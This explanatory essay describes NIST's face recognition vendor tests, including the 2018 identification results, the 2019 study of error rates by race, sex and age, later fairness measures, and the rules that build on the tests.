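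In February 2017 NIST began testing verification continuously. Developers can submit a new algorithm whenever it is ready, up to once every four months, and NIST posts results within weeks. In July 2023, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, NIST split FRVT in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) took over verification and identification, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) took on tasks such as estimating age and detecting doctored photographs.

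### The 2018 identification test

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports NIST's largest test up to that time, which covered 127 algorithms from at least 40 developers. The main set held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, mostly police mugshots. Smaller sets came from webcams, photojournalism and surveillance video.

To measure progress, NIST exactly repeated the test from its 2014 report, using the same mugshots and webcam pictures and a database of 1.6 million people. That report had covered algorithms from October 2013.

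| Type of miss | Best in October 2013 | Best in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the first 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person below a threshold that allows false alarms in 0.1% of searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Because the photographs were the same, this is much better evidence of progress in software than the comparison of 2002 with 2006. Algorithms from at least 28 developers now beat the best algorithm of 2013. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to convolutional neural networks, which learn from large numbers of example images what to look for in a face. Between 2010 and 2013, before developers adopted these networks, the leading company had cut its misses by at most about 30%.

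The gain was smaller with a strict threshold, about sixfold instead of nearly twentyfold. Algorithms had the same weakness on the newer, harder set of 12 million people. Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches, but it missed 15.8% when the threshold allowed false alarms in 0.1% of searches. The best algorithm at that threshold missed 10.7%. In many of these misses, the algorithm had found the right person, but with a score too low to tell apart from a stranger's.

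Time and family resemblance explain some of the remaining errors. Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first 0.32% of the time when the photographs were two years apart, and 1.6% of the time when they were 18 years apart. A weaker algorithm's failure rate rose from 2.1% to 15.4%. None of the five algorithms that NIST tested on twins could tell identical twins or same-sex fraternal twins apart. Accuracy also varied enormously between developers, with some error rates above 50% on some tasks.

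### Results in 2026

In early 2023 the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces correctly in the test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. By August 2026 the gaps in accuracy between the leaders were narrowing and companies were competing on other things, such as recognising faces in profile, according to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026).

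Algorithms ranked well below the best have also become accurate at verification. In March 2026 an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th among more than 350 on border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. The best system in 2006 wrongly rejected about the same share at a false match rate of one in a thousand. The photographs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the change is large.

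The top algorithms are so close in accuracy that it is hard to call any one of them the most accurate. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the August 2026 identification results. Singal (2026) reports in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that a little-known American newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose high on the same leaderboard in September. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that the leader in verification changes from one set of photographs to another and that differences between demographic groups persist. For a buyer, results on photographs like its own are more useful than knowing which algorithm came first.

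NIST has also tightened entry to the identification test. Since 2019 it had required developers to show high accuracy in verification first. In October 2026 it set a new minimum verification accuracy for new participants, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). This is sensible, since software that can't reliably compare two faces has little chance of finding one among millions. But the published results will include less information about the weakest products on the market.

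### From the laboratory to the street

The most common practical objection is that these scores may not predict how a system performs in use. Developers submit prototypes, which may differ from what they sell, and most of the photographs show people facing a camera under reasonable lighting. A shop camera records people who are moving, looking away or badly lit.

NIST has never hidden this. Phillips and colleagues wrote that FERET was "designed to measure laboratory performance", and the 2006 test was not meant to measure systems in operation either. NIST can also reply that its 2018 test included webcam and surveillance images, and that newer algorithms cope better with poor pictures. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, cites tests by NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency in which a poor quality score did not always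 predict a failed match.

Those replies are fair about the algorithm, but an operator also chooses the cameras, the database, the threshold and what staff do after an alert. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops, and the Federal Trade Commission found that the system produced thousands of false matches. Even an algorithm that scores well in the laboratory can make frequent mistakes in a crowd. If a camera scans 10,000 passers-by a day and 0.1% of searches raise a false alarm, staff will get about ten false alarms a day, whether or not anyone on the watchlist walks past. NIST's results are good evidence for choosing between algorithms, but an operator still has to test the whole system where it will run.

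### Consent

The other objection is that the people in the photographs did not agree to help companies measure and improve their products. Someone who applies for a visa or is arrested has little choice about being photographed, and some of those arrested will never have been convicted of anything.

NIST's answer is partly legal. Its Research Protections Office decided that a similar test, of fingerprint software, is "not human subjects research" under the federal rule that protects people who take part in studies, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cites the same rule. A practical defence is that governments already search these kinds of photographs with this kind of software, and that a test on a few thousand volunteers could not show how often a search of 12 million people goes wrong. NIST also keeps the photographs from the developers.

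The practical defence is stronger than the legal one, because errors in these systems can harm the same people whose photographs NIST uses. The legal answer establishes which rules apply to the research, but not whether an applicant or a suspect would have agreed to the use of their photograph.

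## Error rates by race, sex and age: the 2019 report and since

An error rate averaged over millions of people can't show whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. By 2019 many people believed that face recognition made more mistakes with some groups, but much of the evidence they cited came from a different technology. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found that the programs did badly on Black women. The most quoted figure was an error rate of nearly 35%, according to Parker's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published in 2020 by the Security Industry Association, a trade body.

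A program that guesses sex looks at one face and picks from categories its developers built in. A face recognition system compares two faces and has no such categories, so the MIT results couldn't show how well face recognition worked for different groups. They were still a good reason to check, as was a Georgetown University report on what biased errors could mean in policing. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), better known as NISTIR 8280, measured differences in performance between groups, which NIST calls demographic differentials, on a very large scale.

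### Photographs and pairs

The team ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three collections are mostly good portraits, but the border photographs are worse because officers have little time and little control over the surroundings.

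All four collections recorded sex and age, but only the mugshots recorded race. For the others, the team used country of birth as a proxy for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. The proxy is reasonable for those countries but rough, because a single country can contain many ethnic groups.

The false match rate also depends on which strangers are compared. Older tests paired people at random, so many pairs differed in sex, age or ethnicity and were easy to tell apart. This made systems look much safer than they are, because an impostor would probably use the passport of someone who looks similar. When the NIST team made 195 billion comparisons between application photographs, the false match rate rose as the pairs became more alike in sex, age and country. An earlier Department of Homeland Security study, using one leading algorithm, had found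 that pairing strangers by age, sex and race raised the rate about a hundredfold.

### False matches

The largest differences were in false matches, where the software matches photographs of two different people. The false match rate often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photographs, it was highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, slightly lower for those born in South Asia and Central America, and generally lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. It was two to five times as high for women as for men. It was also higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

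In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. The order of the groups depended on sex and on the algorithm.

Several algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. The obvious explanation is that the developers trained them on more East Asian faces. In NIST's announcement, lead author Patrick Grother called the result encouraging for that reason, but the study didn't test the explanation.

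The other exception was in database search, which the team tested on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Many search algorithms raised more false alarms for African American women, but a few had no detectable difference between groups. Grother and colleagues name Idemia and NEC among the developers of those few, and NEC's algorithm was also one of the most accurate they had tested. Search algorithms have an advantage here because they can use the whole database to adjust their scores, while verification algorithms have only two photographs.

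### False non-matches

A false non-match occurs when the software fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. The rate of these errors usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three. It varied more between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%. An accurate algorithm makes so few of these errors that even a threefold difference between groups affects few people.

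The groups with the highest error rates also differed by type of photograph. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates and Black people the lowest. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates, especially older people. Women and younger people often had higher rates too, but there were too many exceptions to make this a general rule.

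Image quality explains much of this. A false non-match happens when two pictures of one person look different, which bad lighting or a badly placed camera can cause. Police photographers work to a standard that takes account of both dark and light skin, whereas a border camera used in a hurry may underexpose a dark face. When both pictures were good application photographs, false non-matches were so rare that the team struggled to measure any difference. False matches are harder to fix with a better camera, because an algorithm can rate two people's faces as similar even in sharp pictures.

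The groups may have differed in how many years passed between photographs, which could also explain the mugshot result because faces change with age. The team had not yet checked this when it published.

### One threshold for everyone

Whether a study finds these differences depends on how it sets the threshold. Most real systems use one threshold for everybody because they usually can't adjust it for the person in the picture. NIST therefore kept each algorithm's threshold the same for all groups and measured both false matches and false non-matches. Most academic studies instead fixed the false match rate and reported only each group's false non-match rate.

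That is misleading, as an invented example shows. An algorithm gives pairs of faces from group B higher similarity scores than pairs from group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate, one threshold for both | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| False non-match rate, one threshold for both | 2% | 1% |
| False non-match rate, separate thresholds that each allow 1 false match in 100,000 | 2% | 4% |

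A study that holds the false match rate equal across groups reports only the last row. It concludes that the system wrongly rejects group B twice as often as group A. At a real border gate with one threshold for everyone, the system would wrongly reject group B half as often as group A and falsely match its members 100 times as often. The study therefore misses the larger problem, which is false matches, and gets the direction of the difference in false rejections wrong.

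Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and elsewhere had found the same pattern in mugshots, with more false matches and fewer false non-matches for African Americans than for white people. Grother and colleagues advise readers to discount another study, of 724 people, partly because it held the false match rate fixed.

### How small rates grow in a large database

In a database search, even a small false match rate can produce many false matches, because each search compares a face with many photographs. One reaction to the 2019 results was that even the worst false match rates were tiny, which is a fair point for a phone that compares its owner's face with only one stored photograph.

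Suppose a database holds 100,000 people and the system searches for someone who isn't in it. By the formula that links the two false-alarm rates, a false match rate of one in a million gives a wrong hit in about 9.5% of such searches. For a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000, that rises to about 63%.

This calculation assumes that everyone in the database is equally easy to confuse with the person searched for. In practice most false matches are between people of the same group, so the risk also depends on who is enrolled. For a person from group i, the more general formula is:

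$$\text{FPIR}_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \text{FMR}_{ij})^{n_j}$$

Here FPIR is the share of such searches that return a wrong person, n_j is the number of people from group j in the database, and FMR_ij is the rate at which groups i and j falsely match. In NIST's example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match each other once in 10 million, and men and women never match. About 18% of searches for women then return a wrong person, compared with 0.8% for men, even though women are a fifth of the database.

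Both formulas assume that comparisons are independent, and NIST warns that this assumption is wrong for some algorithms. Some developers adjust each score according to the rest of the database, and others build an index that lets the software skip most comparisons. With some of these algorithms, the false alarm rate stays about the same as the database grows, so the only way to know how their error rates differ between groups is to test them on searches.

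When an operator can't choose a better algorithm, NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. This reduces false alarms for that group but causes more misses.

### What the team did not study

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences they found. They did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because software that estimates skin tone might have its own demographic differences. They also did not retrain any algorithm to see whether the gaps would shrink. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the training photographs from the effects of the algorithm or the faces themselves.

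NIST has since become more definite about the cause, attributing uneven false match rates to developers who neither train on diverse enough faces nor train their software to equalise the rates. The Chinese algorithms are consistent with this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it because they may differ from the others in many ways besides their training data.

The team used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, so its figures may not hold for either. It also did not average results across algorithms, because it considered such an average as meaningless as the average temperature of Montreal and Miami. A buyer uses one algorithm, and the annexes have more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually one for each algorithm. This is sound statistics, but it left journalists and lawmakers without a single number to cite, so each side chose its own.

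### What industry and civil liberties groups concluded

Parker, speaking for the industry, argued that face recognition works far better across groups than the press had reported, and that differences between groups were "undetectable" in the most accurate technologies. The American Civil Liberties Union took the study as government confirmation that the technology was biased, and warned that a single false match could lead to a missed flight, an interrogation or a wrongful arrest.

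Parker is right that large differences are not inevitable, since some developers had avoided them. The most even search algorithms were also among the most accurate, which suggests that buyers don't have to trade accuracy for fairness. But "undetectable" described false alarms from a few search algorithms on one set of American mugshots, not verification, where the largest differences appeared. Parker also quotes a passage that calls the differences "much smaller", which comes from the part of the report on false non-matches.

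The industry's other argument is that the absolute rates are low. Parker gives the example of an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. If a system used the same threshold to compare a face with each of 1,000 people in a database, it would return a wrong person in about 63% of searches for Black women and 9.5% for white men. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for searching, but the gap between the groups could remain.

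Parker's argument about Somalia is stronger. One accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for people born there and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, whose largest ethnic groups Parker considers closely related. Such a large difference suggests that something besides ethnicity, perhaps the cameras or mislabelled photographs, affected some of the results.

The civil liberties interpretation is right about most of the algorithms, which did have demographic differences, but it overstates the findings if it treats every algorithm as equally biased. Some critics also objected that NIST's photographs were better than those in real use. This does little to defend the industry on false matches, because the rates already differed widely between demographic groups in good portraits.

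The two sides also disagree about police investigations. When detectives search without a threshold, the software returns a list of the same length for everyone, and Grother and colleagues agree that differences in its false positive rate are "immaterial". How well a person checks the list does matter, and they cite evidence that people vary widely in this skill and that the race and sex of both the reviewer and the face affect the result.

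Parker relied on human review as a safeguard, and wrote that American police had used the technology for over a decade with no example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. But in January 2020 Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face recognition search wrongly linked him to a shop theft. The case became public that June. It shows that human review can fail, though not how often such arrests happen.

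### Measuring the gap since 2022

To track progress, NIST needed a way to summarize one algorithm's error rates across dozens of groups. It published a draft on how to do this, NIST IR 8429, in July 2022. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the differences between groups had shrunk as developers worked on them, but that it was hard to say by how much.

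The simplest measure divides the worst group's false match rate by the best group's. Another divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates (for four groups, the fourth root of their product). A third, the Gini coefficient, comes from economics, where it measures income inequality. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more equal rates.

These measures can disagree. Suppose algorithm A makes 1, 10, 10 and 10 false matches per million comparisons for four groups, and algorithm B makes 2, 2, 2 and 16. The worst-to-best ratio is 10 for A and 8 for B, so B looks fairer. Dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean gives about 1.8 for A and 4.8 for B, so A looks fairer. The second measure seems better here, because B's false match rate is much higher for one group than for the others, while A's high ratio comes from one group with an unusually low rate.

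*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, who similarly concluded that no single measure is reliable. A good fairness score also does not mean that a system works, because software that declared every pair of faces a match would treat all groups equally.

NIST now publishes several measures in a regularly updated table for verification. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the table covers 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of about one in 33,000, then compares photos of different people of the same sex, age band and region.

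The gaps can still be very wide. NIST's charts for innovatrics_011, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, show a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate is about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under. For Nigerian women over 65 it is one in 72, roughly 220 times the rate for the Polish men.

Search algorithms vary just as much. In results that NIST explained in December 2025, it set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women raised a false alarm. For one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was 40%, about 200 times as high. Part of the difference arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but the rate was still about 60 times as high after adjusting for this. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern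 European women.

The verification results of September 2026 still showed differences between groups, according to Singal. Some developers have clearly reduced these differences, so it is hard to excuse the rest as a limit of the technology. Developers have had a weak incentive to reduce them. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that companies entered NIST's tests mainly to lower their overall false non-match rates, and a company can do well on that measure even if its false matches mostly affect a few groups.

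### Rules that use the tests

NIST can't require anyone to use a fairer algorithm, but others have built on its work. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, from 2024, requires testers to report the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An earlier technical report on demographic factors in biometrics, ISO/IEC (2021), has a section on NIST's face recognition test.

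Virginia went further with a 2022 law on police use of face recognition. It requires an algorithm that NIST has evaluated, with a true positive rate of at least 98% on relevant photographs and only minimal differences between demographic groups. The 98% requirement limits missed matches but not false matches, where NIST found the largest differences between groups.

NIST's final digital identity guidelines, which many organisations outside government also follow, came out in August 2025 without the references to equity that were in earlier drafts, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025).

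None of this settles how large a difference is acceptable. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally set a limit for any use of biometrics, and suggested that a limit should depend on the harm an error would do. A false match at a casino might give the wrong person a free meal, while one on a police watchlist could lead to an arrest. Virginia's law covers police use, where the harm can be severe, but it gives no number for "minimal".
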